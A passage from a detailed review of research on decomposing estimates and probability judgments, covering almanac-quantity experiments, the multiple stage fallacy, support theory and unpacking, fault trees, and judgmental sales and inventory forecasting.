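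The largest gain, on auto accidents, conflicts with other figures in the same paper. The true figure was 24.1 million, but in the paper's table of quartiles, a quarter of the split estimates were below about 1.2 million and a quarter were above about 63 million. Even if all the other estimates had been exactly right, these would make the average error ratio at least 2.7, so the quartiles and the reported ratio of 1.86 cannot both be correct. A ratio of 2.7 would still be far better than 93.

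### Why large numbers benefit

MacGregor and Armstrong suspected that people who have no feel for a very large number replace it with one that seems more reasonable, and so guess too low. Several of their results fit this explanation. Three-quarters of the direct estimates of the area of the United States were below about 2 million square miles, and a quarter were 10,000 or less, roughly the size of Massachusetts. The middle half of the split estimates ran from about 2.5 million to 5.8 million, a range that includes the true figure.

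Splitting pushed most estimates upwards. On eight of the ten questions, both the upper and lower quartiles were higher for split estimates than for direct ones. The increase corrected direct estimates that were too low, but it was sometimes too large. The middle half of the direct estimates for athletic shoes ran from 1 million to 100 million pairs, which included the true figure of 23.4 million. The middle half of the split estimates ran from about 56 million to 690 million, so most of them were too high.

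Part of the benefit on large quantities may therefore come from two biases offsetting each other. If so, the result may not carry over to very small quantities, such as MacGregor and Armstrong's example of the chance of dying of botulism next year. They expected people to guess too high on these, so an upward push from breaking up the estimate would increase the error. None of their ten questions had a very small answer.

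Splitting hurt estimates of Argentine immigration in a similar way. The middle half of the direct estimates ran from about 2,000 to 20,000 people a year, which includes the true figure of 2,800, while the middle half of the split estimates ran from about 4,000 to 550,000. The split included the population of the United States, then about 260 million, so the other parts had to reduce that number by a factor of more than 90,000. People can't easily tell one in 1,000 from one in 100,000 by intuition, and confusing them makes the estimate wrong by a factor of 100.

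The researchers had added an extreme number to a question that had none. They had assumed that people would know the population, but the median estimate was wrong by a factor of almost two. The parts were also no easier to estimate than the total. Splitting the question about bank failures, which also used the population, nearly doubled the error.

Whether the parts were easier was a slightly better guide to success than the number of digits. MacGregor and Armstrong compared the spread of answers for the parts and the whole on six of the questions:

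| Question | Digits | Were the parts easier? | Did splitting help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50-cent coin | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| US presidents | 2 | Yes | No |
| Argentine immigrants | 4 | No | No |
| Bank failures | 4 | No | No |
| *TV Guide* | 8 | No | No |
| Wheat | 10 | Yes | Yes |

A rule based on how easy the parts are to estimate predicts five of the six results. A rule based on the number of digits predicts four, missing the coin and *TV Guide*. Six questions are too few to prove that one rule is better, but the *TV Guide* result suggests that a poor split does not improve an estimate even when the number is large.

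People's ratings of their own knowledge are less informative about whether splitting an estimate will help. Subjects rated their knowledge of wheat production at 2.24 out of 10 and of Argentine immigration at 2.15, but splitting cut the error on wheat to less than a sixth of its original size and multiplied the error on immigration by almost ten.

### Confidence and ranges

MacGregor and Armstrong found that splitting a question made people less confident in their answers. People who split a question expected 32.6 percent of their estimates to be within 10 percent of the truth, and 9.0 percent were. For direct estimates, the figures were 38.9 and 10.9 percent. The gap between expectation and performance was therefore 23.6 percentage points with splitting and 28.0 without it.

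All of this improvement came from preventing some enormous errors, since the share of nearly correct answers fell slightly. Splitting is therefore more useful for judging whether a cost will be in the millions or the billions than for choosing between two bids that differ by 5 percent.

Many decisions also require a range, or a full probability distribution, which states how likely each possible value is. In *Divide and Conquer?*, Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993) studied how splitting affects the accuracy and calibration of such distributions. Hora, Dodd and Hora also studied judgments of this kind that year. According to MacGregor and Armstrong, they found that splitting was more accurate than direct estimation for three quantities with at least eight digits, including the sales of a chain of drug stores in Hawaii. This agrees with the rule about extreme values, but three quantities add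 little evidence for it.

Experiments gave mixed results on whether splitting makes the task feel easier. Subjects in Henrion and colleagues' experiment said the parts were easier to estimate than the whole, but the Oregon subjects rated their knowledge lower when they worked with splits. This may be because the Oregon subjects rated their knowledge of the overall quantity, not of each part, and had to estimate the US population, which Henrion's team supplied. People could also find every part easier than the whole and still trust the final answer less, because there are more places to go wrong.

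### Who writes the split?

Outside a laboratory, estimators usually have to work out the parts for themselves. Armstrong and colleagues had eleven people break two questions into parts themselves and gave another eleven ready-made breakdowns. The first group's answers to both questions were less accurate, but the differences were not significant, and with so few people only a very large difference would have been.

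In *Creating Algorithms as an Aid to Judgment*, Lichtenstein, MacGregor and Slovic (1989) trained people to split factual questions into parts themselves. For each question, people saw a wrong answer and judged whether it was too high or too low. They answered four questions, took lessons in splitting, then wrote a split for each of four more. Most learned to write splits, but accuracy rose only from 65 to 69 percent, according to the paper's 1990 version. Guessing would give 50 percent, and the increase was only marginally significant.

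This test may have missed some of the benefit. Suppose the true answer is 1 million and the researchers propose 500,000. A person who improves their own estimate from 10,000 to 300,000 will still say, wrongly, that the proposed figure is too high. On the other hand, training in splitting cannot supply the facts an estimate needs. Lichtenstein and colleagues also found that people could split a question well and still seriously bias the result by using wrong facts.

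An earlier experiment suggests that people need to understand a way of breaking up a problem to reuse it. Lichtenstein and MacGregor (1984), in *Structuring as an Aid to Performance in Base-Rate Problems*, gave students problems that required combining how common something is with imperfect evidence about a particular case. A ready-made procedure helped on the first problem, but on the second, students who had received it did no better than those without help. Students who had a tutorial did best, with 42 percent of their answers within 0.10 of the correct probability on the first problem and 31 percent on the second. Just listing the relevant factors did not help, and many students made arithmetic mistakes.

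Groups may be better than individuals at breaking questions into parts. Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues (2026), in *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, had 60 groups of four discuss general-knowledge questions in online chatrooms. Everyone first guessed alone. The researchers then told half the groups to combine their guesses however they liked, and the other half to break each question into parts and work out a new answer. For example, a group estimating the height of the Eiffel Tower might compare it to a building of 100 storeys, each 3.5 metres high.

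The groups that split the questions had errors only about a quarter of a standard deviation lower. The 95 percent confidence interval for that difference included zero (−0.09 to 0.61), although a rank-based test was significant (p = 0.039). The comparison also covered only 60 of the 90 conversations in the splitting condition and 69 of the 89 in the other, and the missing conversations could have changed a result this small.

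In another experiment, Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues told all 160 participants to split questions into parts, half of them working alone and half in groups of four. People working alone improved their estimates more on questions they had split than on questions they just answered twice. This is some evidence that splitting a question yourself helps, but nobody spent the same time thinking about a question without splitting it, so the extra effort alone might explain the improvement.

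The groups improved more than the individuals. Their members more often made remarks such as "too much" or "too little", and people whose conversations included more of these remarks later made smaller errors. A likely reason is that splitting a question brings out assumptions that other people can correct. A person working alone writes down the same assumptions but has nobody to challenge them.

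### From almanac facts to practical estimates

The three main experiments used 31 questions in total, and the same few researchers ran them. Armstrong worked on the 1975 and 1994 studies, and MacGregor on the 1988 and 1994 studies. The small number of questions is a more serious limitation than the use of students. Testing another thousand people would give a more precise error ratio for the wheat question, but would not show whether that question is typical. MacGregor and Armstrong say they do not know how much their choice of problems affected the findings.

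Their digit rule is also hard to apply to a new problem, because the number of digits depends on the unit. The area of the United States has seven digits in square miles and ten in acres. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* gives looser advice. It recommends splitting mainly for highly uncertain quantities, such as those in the millions or in an unfamiliar unit. For an important estimate, MacGregor and Armstrong suggest a trial with about 20 people to check whether the quantity is likely to be extreme.

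All 31 questions were about existing facts, and the researchers chose quantities that they could divide into a few parts and recombine with simple arithmetic. They could discard a question that had no natural split, which a planner facing a real decision often cannot do. The results are therefore better evidence of how well people use a good split than of how often they can find one.

In other respects, the experiments may understate how much splitting can help. The subjects had to work from memory, but someone making a real estimate could look up facts such as the population of the United States and guess only the rest. They could also split the same question in several ways and compare the answers. MacGregor and Lichtenstein tried something similar in 1991, asking people to reconcile two estimates of the same quantity that they had reached by different methods. Most chose a figure between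 the two. This reduces error if one estimate is too high and the other too low, but if both splits rely on the same wrong fact, the compromise will also be wrong.

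## Does splitting help when the question is whether an event will happen?

There is less evidence on splitting for yes-or-no events than for quantities, and two experiments that tested splitting directly on such events produced conflicting results. The form of the split also matters a great deal. An event tends to seem unlikely when people list the steps it requires, and likely when they list the ways it could happen.

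Splitting has less room to improve probabilities than estimates of very large numbers, where it brought huge gains. An uninformed estimate of a wheat harvest can be off by a factor of a million, but even someone who knows nothing about an event can guarantee a Brier score of 0.25 by answering 50 percent.

### Two experiments with different results

In *The consistency, coherence and calibration of holistic, decomposed and recomposed judgemental probability*, Wright, Saunders and Ayton (1988) studied 36 people who forecast both simple and compound real events. A strike, for example, is a simple event, and a strike followed by an early election is a compound one. The researchers compared direct forecasts of compound events with "recomposed" forecasts, calculated from the same people's judgments of the parts. If someone puts the chance of a strike at 50 percent and the chance of an early election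 after a strike at 20 percent, the recomposed forecast is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10 percent.

The recomposed forecasts were no better than the direct ones in calibration or in resolution, which is the ability to tell events that happen from events that don't. When the subjects forecast directly, they did about as well on compound events as on simple ones. If "a strike and an election" is no harder to judge than "a strike", there is little to gain from dividing the question.

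*Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* found the opposite with graduate business students and 32 general-knowledge questions. Its two experiments compared direct answers with conditional decompositions like the one in the flight-delay example. The students filled in the questionnaire more than once, and the decomposed answers changed less from one occasion to the next. The decomposed answers were also more accurate on a quadratic scoring rule, the same type of rule as the Brier score.

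*Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* attributes the improvement to combining several judgments, which reduces random error and makes the final answers less extreme.

Random error is unlikely to explain why the two experiments disagree, because multiplying probabilities also reduces random error. Suppose the chance of one event is 70 percent, the chance of a second given the first is 60 percent, and each judgment has an independent error with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The error in the product has a standard deviation of about 9 points, much the same as in the flight-delay example.

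A more promising explanation is that splitting can make extreme answers more moderate. A conditional decomposition takes a weighted average of two probabilities, so the result always lies between them. Suppose a student is 95 percent sure that a statement is true. The student then considers a related fact and gives it a 70 percent chance of being true. If the fact held, the student would be 95 percent sure of the statement, but if it did not, only 60 percent sure. The combined answer is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.6, or about 85 percent. If only 80 percent of such statements are true, moving from 95 to 85 percent improves the expected Brier score from 0.183 to 0.162.

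People tend to be too sure of their answers to general-knowledge questions. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports that subjects who gave odds of 100 to 1 that an answer was right were correct 80 percent of the time, when they should have been correct 99 percent of the time. A method that pulls answers towards the middle will do well on questions like these. Multiplying probabilities does not have this effect, because the product is always lower than either probability unless one of them is certain.

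If this explanation is right, much of the benefit may have little to do with the related event. An experimenter could get a similar gain by collecting direct answers and changing every 95 percent to 85 percent. Comparing decomposed answers with these adjusted answers would show whether thinking about the related event brought out any useful knowledge.

The experiments also differed in that one used forecasting questions and the other used factual ones. Wright and colleagues had only 36 subjects, so they could easily have missed a small benefit.

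### Chains of required steps

Forecasters often divide an event into steps that must all succeed. Small errors in the same direction at each step can then add up to a large error in the final estimate. If each of seven steps has an 80 percent chance of success given the earlier ones, the chance that all seven succeed is 0.8⁷, or 21 percent. At 90 percent per step it is 48 percent, and at 95 percent it is 70 percent. A forecaster who treats 80 and 90 percent as roughly the same can therefore be wrong by a factor of more than two.

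Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, argues that such chains usually make events look too unlikely. His main example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. The wiki article *Multiple stage fallacy* lists the six stages that Silver thought Trump had to pass:

- the free-for-all
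- heightened scrutiny
- Iowa and New Hampshire
- winnowing
- delegate accumulation
- the endgame

Silver gave Trump at best a 50 percent chance at each stage, and 0.5⁶ is 1.6 percent.

By late March 2016, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25 percent chance that he would pass the last two, while prediction markets, in which people bet on events, implied a chance of about 75 percent. Trump won the nomination.

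Yudkowsky's main criticism is that people fail to make each probability conditional on the earlier steps. A candidate who reaches the fifth stage has won four contests he might have lost, so he is probably stronger than he seemed at the start.

Suppose, for example, that a candidate has a 20 percent chance of being strong and an 80 percent chance of being weak. A strong candidate has a 90 percent chance of passing any stage, and a weak one has a 40 percent chance. Before the first stage, his chance of passing any given stage is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4, or 50 percent. But each stage he passes makes it more likely that he is strong.

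| Stage | Chance seen from the start | Chance if he has passed every earlier stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 58% |
| 3 | 50% | 68% |
| 4 | 50% | 77% |
| 5 | 50% | 83% |
| 6 | 50% | 87% |
| All six | 1.6% | 11% |

The right answer is 11 percent, which is low but about seven times the 1.6 percent that multiplying the middle column gives. A candidate who has passed the first four stages has a 72 percent chance of passing the last two, close to Trump's odds in the markets. These numbers are invented, but they show that a forecaster could have thought Trump's nomination unlikely in August and likely in March without making a mistake.

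People may know the rule and still fail to follow it. Yudkowsky suspects that people who imagine a surprising success revise their beliefs less than they would if they saw it happen.

People also overlook other ways an event could happen. Suppose it could happen through a chain of steps with a 21 percent chance, or through either of two other routes with a 10 percent chance each. If the routes are independent, the event's total chance is 1 − 0.79 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 36 percent. Yudkowsky does not think this mattered much in Silver's forecast, but says he has often seen the mistake elsewhere.

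Finally, people are reluctant to give very high probabilities. If an event has 24 required steps and a true chance of 90 percent, the average step must have a chance of about 99.6 percent. A forecaster who gives each step 95 percent, which already sounds confident, gets only 29 percent for the event. Warnings about overconfidence can make this worse by discouraging people from saying 99 percent even when it is right. A sceptic can also lower the estimate by adding more steps.

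In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, one reader objected that people are more often overconfident than underconfident. A single forecast can be both. Someone who gives 80 percent to each of seven steps that deserve 95 percent is underconfident about every step, but ends up far too confident that the event will not happen.

### Replies to the criticism

The formula is correct if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps. The three problems Yudkowsky describes are mistakes in choosing the steps and estimating their chances. He nevertheless recommends avoiding the method altogether, and says he has never used it. *Multiple stage fallacy* is more cautious and calls the fallacy "purported".

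Yudkowsky's other example was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work. Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. Yudkowsky called the calculation an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the fallacy. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps. For instance, his probability of the cryonics organisation going out of business assumed that society had not already collapsed.

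Kaufman accepted that it is hard to fully imagine the earlier steps having succeeded. He had tried to do so when estimating the chance that running a simulation of him would be too expensive, reasoning that computers would probably be cheap in a future where everything else had gone well. He had also considered other routes, such as reviving the body itself, but thought the best of them had less than a 0.1 percent chance.

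He did find a problem of the third kind in his first version, which had so many categories for unspecified failures that together they gave a 75 percent chance of failure. He later reduced these and removed steps that were very likely to succeed. He also said he had wanted cryonics to work, and had decided before building the model how high the probability would have to be for him to sign up.

One commenter on Yudkowsky's post thought that even Kaufman's careful version was probably too pessimistic. In that version, the freezing and storage had about a 3 percent chance of going well. The commenter argued that if they did go well, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become a large and successful industry, which would also make revival technology more likely. The commenter therefore expected nine of the ten later failure probabilities to be lower, and doubted that anyone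 could make all these adjustments for about 30 separate steps.

Kaufman defends the method by noting that businesses use it all the time. To predict how many visitors to a website will become customers, a firm estimates the share who pass each step, from the first click to the final payment. In his experience, this works much better than guessing the overall share. But a firm can count how many of the people who reached the payment page paid, so its conditional probabilities come from data and already account for the selection that misled Silver. There is no comparable data on large numbers of candidates like Trump who passed the first four stages.

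A chain could also correct an error in the opposite direction. People sometimes commit the conjunction fallacy, judging a detailed story to be more likely than one of its parts, which it cannot be. Project planners often underestimate delays because they imagine everything going well. Kaufman thinks writing out the steps helps with this, and it may if the planners are realistic about each one. If they give each of seven steps a 95 percent chance when the true figure is 80 percent, they will put the chance of all seven succeeding at about 70 percent when it is about 21 percent.

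The argument therefore depends on whether people's errors on chains are usually larger than their errors on direct forecasts. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) claims that chains give systematically low answers, even with conditional probabilities, and its writer was 75 percent confident that the post's claims were largely correct. But a few examples cannot settle this. Yudkowsky chose Silver's forecast after it had started to look bad, and one surprising event cannot show that 2 percent was wrong, because events with a 2 percent chance do sometimes happen.

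Kaufman asked for more examples in 2016. A later forum post reported that a search for experiments had turned up little. It quoted a 2006 review in which Lawrence and colleagues wrote that researchers had compared decomposed forecasts with a control group of holistic forecasts in only a few cases. The successes they listed mostly involved extending a series of past figures, for example by estimating its trend and seasonal pattern separately, which is very different from multiplying the probabilities of several steps. The post concluded that the evidence for multiplying probabilities was weak.

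Lawrence and colleagues also cite Goodwin and Wright's warning that splitting can reduce accuracy when the extra judgments tire people, or when the parts are less familiar or more complex than the whole. Conditional probabilities are likely examples of such parts. A political forecaster has often thought about who will win a nomination, but has probably never thought about who would win the convention after a surprising victory in four earlier stages.

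The forum post proposed an experiment in which four forecasters would spend 20 minutes on each question, using either a chain or another method, chosen at random. Together they could make 70 forecasts in under six hours, but a test that small could miss all but a very large effect. If the Brier scores of single forecasts have a standard deviation of about 0.25, the difference between 35 decomposed and 35 direct forecasts would have to exceed roughly 0.12 to be statistically significant. A forecaster who normally scored 0.20 would have to improve to 0.08. Having some people decompose each question while others forecast it directly would help, because some questions are harder than others, but a convincing answer would still probably need hundreds of forecasts.

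### Lists of ways an event could happen

Splitting can also push a probability up. If a forecaster lists several separate ways an event could happen, estimates the probability of each and adds them, the total is often too high to be consistent with their other judgments.

*Support Theory* (1994), by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, explains this by proposing that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different answers. Each description has a level of support, s, which is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. If either A or B must be true, the judged probability of A is

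P(A, B) = s(A) ÷ [s(A) + s(B)].

A more detailed description usually has more support. For a death by homicide, committed either by an acquaintance or by a stranger, the theory predicts

s(homicide) ≤ s(homicide by an acquaintance or a stranger) ≤ s(acquaintance) + s(stranger).

Suppose someone is judging whether a death was a homicide or an accident, and the two have support of 30 and 70. The judged chance of homicide is then 30 percent. If the question mentions acquaintances and strangers as possible killers, and this raises the support for homicide to 40, the judged chance of homicide rises to 36 percent. If the question instead lists traffic accidents, falls and drownings, and this raises the support for an accident to 100, the judged chance of homicide falls to 23 percent. Psychologists call this kind of rewording "unpacking". It may remind people of possibilities they had forgotten,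 or make them pay more attention to ones they already had in mind.

*The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment* (Koehler, Brenner and Tversky, 1997) tested the theory on 115 Stanford students and staff. The subjects read that a college student had taken a particular course and was majoring in economics, political science, psychology or sociology, then judged the chance of each major. The researchers mixed up the questions and changed the students' names so nobody would notice that the four answers belonged together. The four chances should add up to 100 percent, but for 108 of the 115 people they came to more.

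According to the theory, this excess arises because people give too little weight to the alternatives when a question lumps them together. If the four majors have equal support, and people give "some other major" only half the combined support of the three majors it includes, they will judge each major to have a chance of 1 ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.5), or 40 percent, for a total of 160 percent.

The totals were higher for courses that fit social science well, such as statistics, than for courses that fit it badly, such as modern physics. Evidence that supports every option seems to raise the judged chance of each one, although it should not change the total. If someone researches several routes to the same event one at a time, a general fact that makes each route seem more plausible may raise the total more than it should.

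Experts make the same kind of error. Koehler and colleagues cite studies in which physicians and options traders also gave probabilities that added up to more than 100 percent.

### The car that won't start

An older experiment shows how people react when a list leaves something out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein gave college students a fault tree (a diagram of the ways a system can fail) for a car that won't start. It had six main branches for groups of causes, such as battery and fuel problems, and a seventh for all other problems. The students estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch. Some of them saw a version with three of the main branches missing.

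*Facts vs. Fears* reports the results of this 1978 study. The table shows the average percentage of failures that each group assigned to each cause.

| Cause | Full tree (93 people) | Starting, ignition and mischief missing (29) | Battery, fuel and engine missing (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | – |
| Starting system | 19.5 | – | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | – | 34.3 |
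| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 | – |
| Mischief | 5.1 | – | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
| What "all other" should have been | 7.8 | 46.8 | 61.1 |

Students who did not see the starting, ignition and mischief branches should have counted all of those failures under "all other problems". That would have raised their estimate for that category sixfold, to 46.8 percent, but it did not double. They mostly raised their estimates for the branches they could see.

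Professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience made the same mistake. Those who saw the full tree assigned 6.0 percent of failures to "all other problems". Those who saw it with the same three branches missing assigned 21.5 percent, when the figure should have been 44.1. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as ordinary people. The mechanics' figures look somewhat better than that, because about 41 percent of the missing failures went into "all other problems", compared with 16 percent for the students. But the two groups had only 13 and 16 mechanics.

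A second study found that people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely to fail at all. For a forecaster estimating an overall risk, this is the most important result. People tend to assign too little probability to an "anything else" category, so including one does not protect against an incomplete list.

Forgetting is one possible reason. Two others are that the categories are ambiguous and that people trust whoever drew the tree to have included the important causes. Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested these three explanations against each other in *WHERE IS THE FAULT IN FAULT-TREES*. It would be reasonable to trust an expert's diagram, but that trust gives no protection when the expert has missed something.

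Dividing a project into more required steps can raise the estimated chance of failure even when the work is the same. Suppose a city divides the opening of a tram line into seven steps and an official gives each an 80 percent chance of success. Multiplying these gives a 21 percent chance of opening on time. If the city had grouped the same work into two broad steps and the official had also given each of those 80 percent, the estimate would have been 64 percent. Listing seven steps instead of two raises the estimated chance of failure from 36 to 79 percent.

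### When more detail lowers a probability

Unpacking an event does not always raise its judged probability. In *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001) asked 162 first-year students questions about cases such as Sarah, a happy eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. Some students judged how likely it was that Sarah hated some types of pets. Others judged the same event described as hating "tarantulas or some other types of pets", or "horses or some other types of pets".

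Across all the questions, the average judged probability was 56.2 percent with no example, 57.3 percent with a typical example, such as tarantulas, and 44.6 percent with an untypical one, such as horses. In an earlier study by Hadjichristidis and other colleagues, students thought death from "asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause" less likely than death from "a natural cause".

These results contradict support theory's claim that a more detailed description of an event never has less support. The researchers suggest that people judge a category by its typical members, so naming a typical one changes little and naming an odd one lowers the average estimate. Reminding people of the odd example was not enough to lower it. Students who memorised a list of words that included "horses" before answering the plain question gave an average estimate of 55.0 percent.

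However, each student in this experiment made a single judgment about the whole category, whereas a forecaster who decomposes a question judges each possibility separately and adds the answers. Adding a low estimate for "horses" to the others cannot reduce the total. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how to word a question than about whether sums of separate estimates are too high.

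Neither result shows whether the longer or the shorter description gives the more accurate answer, which depends on whether the original judgment was too low or too high. *Facts vs. Fears* reports people's estimates of how many Americans die each year from various causes. Their estimate for all cancers was about 46,000, when the true figure was about 328,000, so a list of different cancers that raised the estimate would probably have made it more accurate. Their estimate for botulism was 183, when the true figure was 2, so anything that made botulism seem more likely would have made the estimate worse.

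### Making the answers agree

A forecaster can look for these biases by estimating the same probability in several ways and checking whether the answers agree. If they don't, the forecaster can adjust them until they satisfy the rules of probability, which is called coherence adjustment.

Suppose someone gives a 70 percent chance that a bill will pass and, when asked separately, a 50 percent chance that it will fail. The total is 120 percent. The smallest adjustment that brings the total to 100, measured by squared differences, takes 10 points off each answer, leaving 60 and 40 percent.

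This adjustment always improves the combined score. If the bill passes, the sum of the two squared errors falls from 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 to 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32. If it fails, the sum falls from 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74 to 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72. The gain in both cases is 0.02, the sum of the squared adjustments (0.1² + 0.1²). For the four college majors at 40 percent each, the same method would subtract 15 points from each answer, leaving 25 percent, and would reduce the sum of squared errors from 0.84 to 0.75 whichever major was correct.

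The guarantee covers only the total error across all the answers, and the forecaster may care about only one of them. If the bill passes, lowering its estimated chance from 70 to 60 percent makes that forecast worse. The gain is also limited by how much the answers disagree. A person who says 90 percent for passing and 10 percent for failing is coherent, and so gains nothing from the adjustment even if the bill has no chance of passing.

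Wright and colleagues found that forecasters' coherence was not closely related to their accuracy, though they had expected coherent forecasters to be accurate. They also found that most subjects were more coherent when they gave probabilities than when they gave odds, such as 3 to 1, and 29 of the 36 were better calibrated.

Comparing a direct estimate with a step-by-step one can still show a forecaster which assumptions to check. Suppose a forecaster directly estimates a 40 percent chance of success, but multiplying the chances of seven required steps, at 80 percent each, gives 21 percent. For the direct estimate to be right, the steps would need an average chance of about 88 percent. The forecaster can then check whether any step becomes nearly certain once the earlier ones have succeeded, or can be bypassed. If neither is true, the direct estimate is probably too high.

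## Does judging part by part help with real projects, sales and candidates?

Studies of sales, spending, working time, patients and job applicants have given mixed results. Splitting an estimate into parts has made some sales forecasts modestly more accurate and others much less accurate. It usually raises people's estimates of time and cost, which helps only if they would otherwise have been too low. With patients and applicants, the clearest gain comes from combining the separate ratings with a formula rather than in one's head.

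### Trend, season and noise

A bicycle shop's monthly sales might rise over the years, peak every summer, and vary for no obvious reason. Edmundson (1990), in *Decomposition; a strategy for judgemental forecasting*, gave people a graphical program for judging these components one at a time. The user first modelled the trend, and the program removed it from the data. The user then did the same with the seasonal pattern and looked for anything worth extending in the remaining noise. Finally, the program recombined the components.

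These forecasts were significantly more accurate than unaided judgment. They also beat a standard statistical method that removes the seasonal pattern and then averages past figures, weighting recent ones most. Armstrong and Green report in *Forecasting Methods and Principles* that three trained postgraduates who forecast 68 monthly series had errors 7 percent lower than the statistical method's, and 35 novices who forecast five series each had errors 5 percent lower. The program's users had better graphs than unaided forecasters as well as separate questions, so we can't tell from the comparison with unaided judgment how much of the gain came from splitting.

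Several unusual events can also affect sales at once, such as a price cut, a rail strike and a heatwave. Webby, O'Connor and Edmundson (2005) found that forecasters did better when they estimated the effect of each event separately than when they estimated the combined effect.

Another way to split a forecast is to separate forces that push in opposite directions. For example, more traffic tends to increase road deaths while safer cars reduce them, so a forecaster might project miles driven and deaths per mile separately. Armstrong, Collopy and Yokum tested this approach in *Decomposition by Causal Forces*, using 12 series, including airline revenues and highway safety, and 800 forecasts for one to ten periods ahead. Splitting cut the typical percentage error by more than half for the nine series that fully or partly met their conditions for a good split, and made little difference for the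 other three. However, a statistical method projected the parts, so this is evidence about choosing a split, not about how well people judge the parts.

People can also misjudge a trend because of what they want to be true. In *Introduction to the Special Issue on Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues describe a study in which Comerford and Soll questioned more than 2,000 Americans about economic and political trends. Asking directly whether something was rising or falling invited answers that reflected political loyalties. Comerford and Soll recommend asking instead for the level at two dates and calculating the change.

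*Judgmental forecasting* (Lawrence, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), the review that found few tests of splitting, describes many proposals for it as resting on "an act of faith" or on the audit trail that splitting leaves. An audit trail helps a manager defend a forecast, but it does not make the forecast more accurate. Edmundson's method asks for only three judgments, each about something visible on a chart, so it largely avoids the unfamiliar parts and tiring extra judgments that Goodwin and Wright warned about in *Improving judgmental time series forecasting* (1993).

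### When the total is steadier than its parts

A company that sells two products can forecast each and add the results, or forecast total sales directly. Kremer, Siemsen and Thomas, in *The Sum and Its Parts*, compared these methods with 597 students. Each student saw 80 periods of artificial sales data, then forecast 30 more, one period at a time. The sales of the two products were unrelated in some versions. In others they rose and fell together, as they might when the economy changes, and in others they moved in opposite directions, as when shoppers choose between a red bicycle and a blue one.

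The table gives the average absolute error in the forecast of total sales. The second column gives the error that the best possible formula would have made.

| Sales of the two products | Best formula | One person forecasts both | Two people forecast one each | Direct forecast of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 70.9 | 84.0 | 82.9 | 88.7 |
| Move together | 97.9 | 120.4 | 111.7 | 124.4 |
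| Move in opposite directions | 17.6 | 45.4 | 59.1 | 19.2 |

Adding separate forecasts reduced the error by 3 to 10 percent in the first two cases, but made it two to three times as large in the third. In that case, one product's sales rose when the other's fell, so total sales hardly changed, and people who saw only the total forecast it almost as well as the best formula. People who saw the products separately saw two lines that varied wildly, and their forecasts varied too, apparently because people like a forecast to resemble the data. The swings in sales cancelled out when the two products were added, but the errors in judgment did not. Showing people the total implied by their two forecasts reduced the error only to 39.3, still twice that of people who forecast the total directly.

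A forecaster therefore cannot assume that a part is easy to judge just because it is smaller. When a new line opens in a city, for example, the numbers of bus and tram passengers might each change a great deal while the total number of trips stays almost the same.

Using two people helped when the products moved together. The random error in the combined forecast had a standard deviation of about 45 with two people and 66 with one, which suggests that a single person tends to make similar mistakes on both products.

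Kremer and colleagues also found that people failed to use one product's sales to interpret the other's. Suppose lasting changes in demand affect both products but temporary ones affect only one. If sales of both suddenly rise, the increase will probably last. People who forecast the products separately missed such clues, which gave direct forecasting an advantage.

In a further test, the researchers showed people a forecast from the best formula for each series before they made their own. When the products were unrelated, that formula had an average error of 80.3. People who saw its forecasts did better than those who didn't, but their errors still averaged between 87 and 93, so they would have been more accurate if they had copied the formula's forecasts.

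### Splitting a stocking decision

Shops also have to decide how much to order, which depends on more than expected sales. Lee and Siemsen (2017), in *Task Decomposition and Newsvendor Decision Making*, ran three experiments in which people either chose an order directly or gave a forecast, an estimate of its uncertainty, and a service level, which is the chance of having enough stock to meet demand. If demand follows a normal distribution, the order is then

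order = forecast + z × standard deviation,

where z is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to the service level. The best service level, called the critical ratio, is the profit lost on a missed sale divided by the sum of that profit and the loss on an unsold item.

Suppose a shop makes $10 on each calendar it sells and loses $30 on each one left over. The critical ratio is 10 ÷ (10 + 30), or 25 percent. If the shop expects to sell 200 calendars, with a standard deviation of 40, it should order about 173 and accept that it will probably run out. A manager who dislikes turning customers away and chooses a service level of 80 percent would order 234, even with a perfect forecast.

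Lee and Siemsen found this kind of mistake. Splitting could improve orders, but not reliably when the critical ratio was below 50 percent, because people set the service level too high. It could also fail when demand was very uncertain, because people's judgments contained too much random error. When the researchers also gave people suggested quantities, splitting was the better method in a wider range of conditions.

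Dividing the work between two people may help when demand is uncertain. In *Two Heads Are Better than One* (2025), one person forecast demand and another set the service level. This improved performance when demand was highly uncertain, because partners adjusted their decisions to offset each other's errors. For example, a person who sees that a partner's forecast is too high can choose a lower service level. That improves the order but makes the service level worse as a separate judgment, so the benefit would disappear if the two people couldn't see each other's answers.

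### Longer estimates of time and cost

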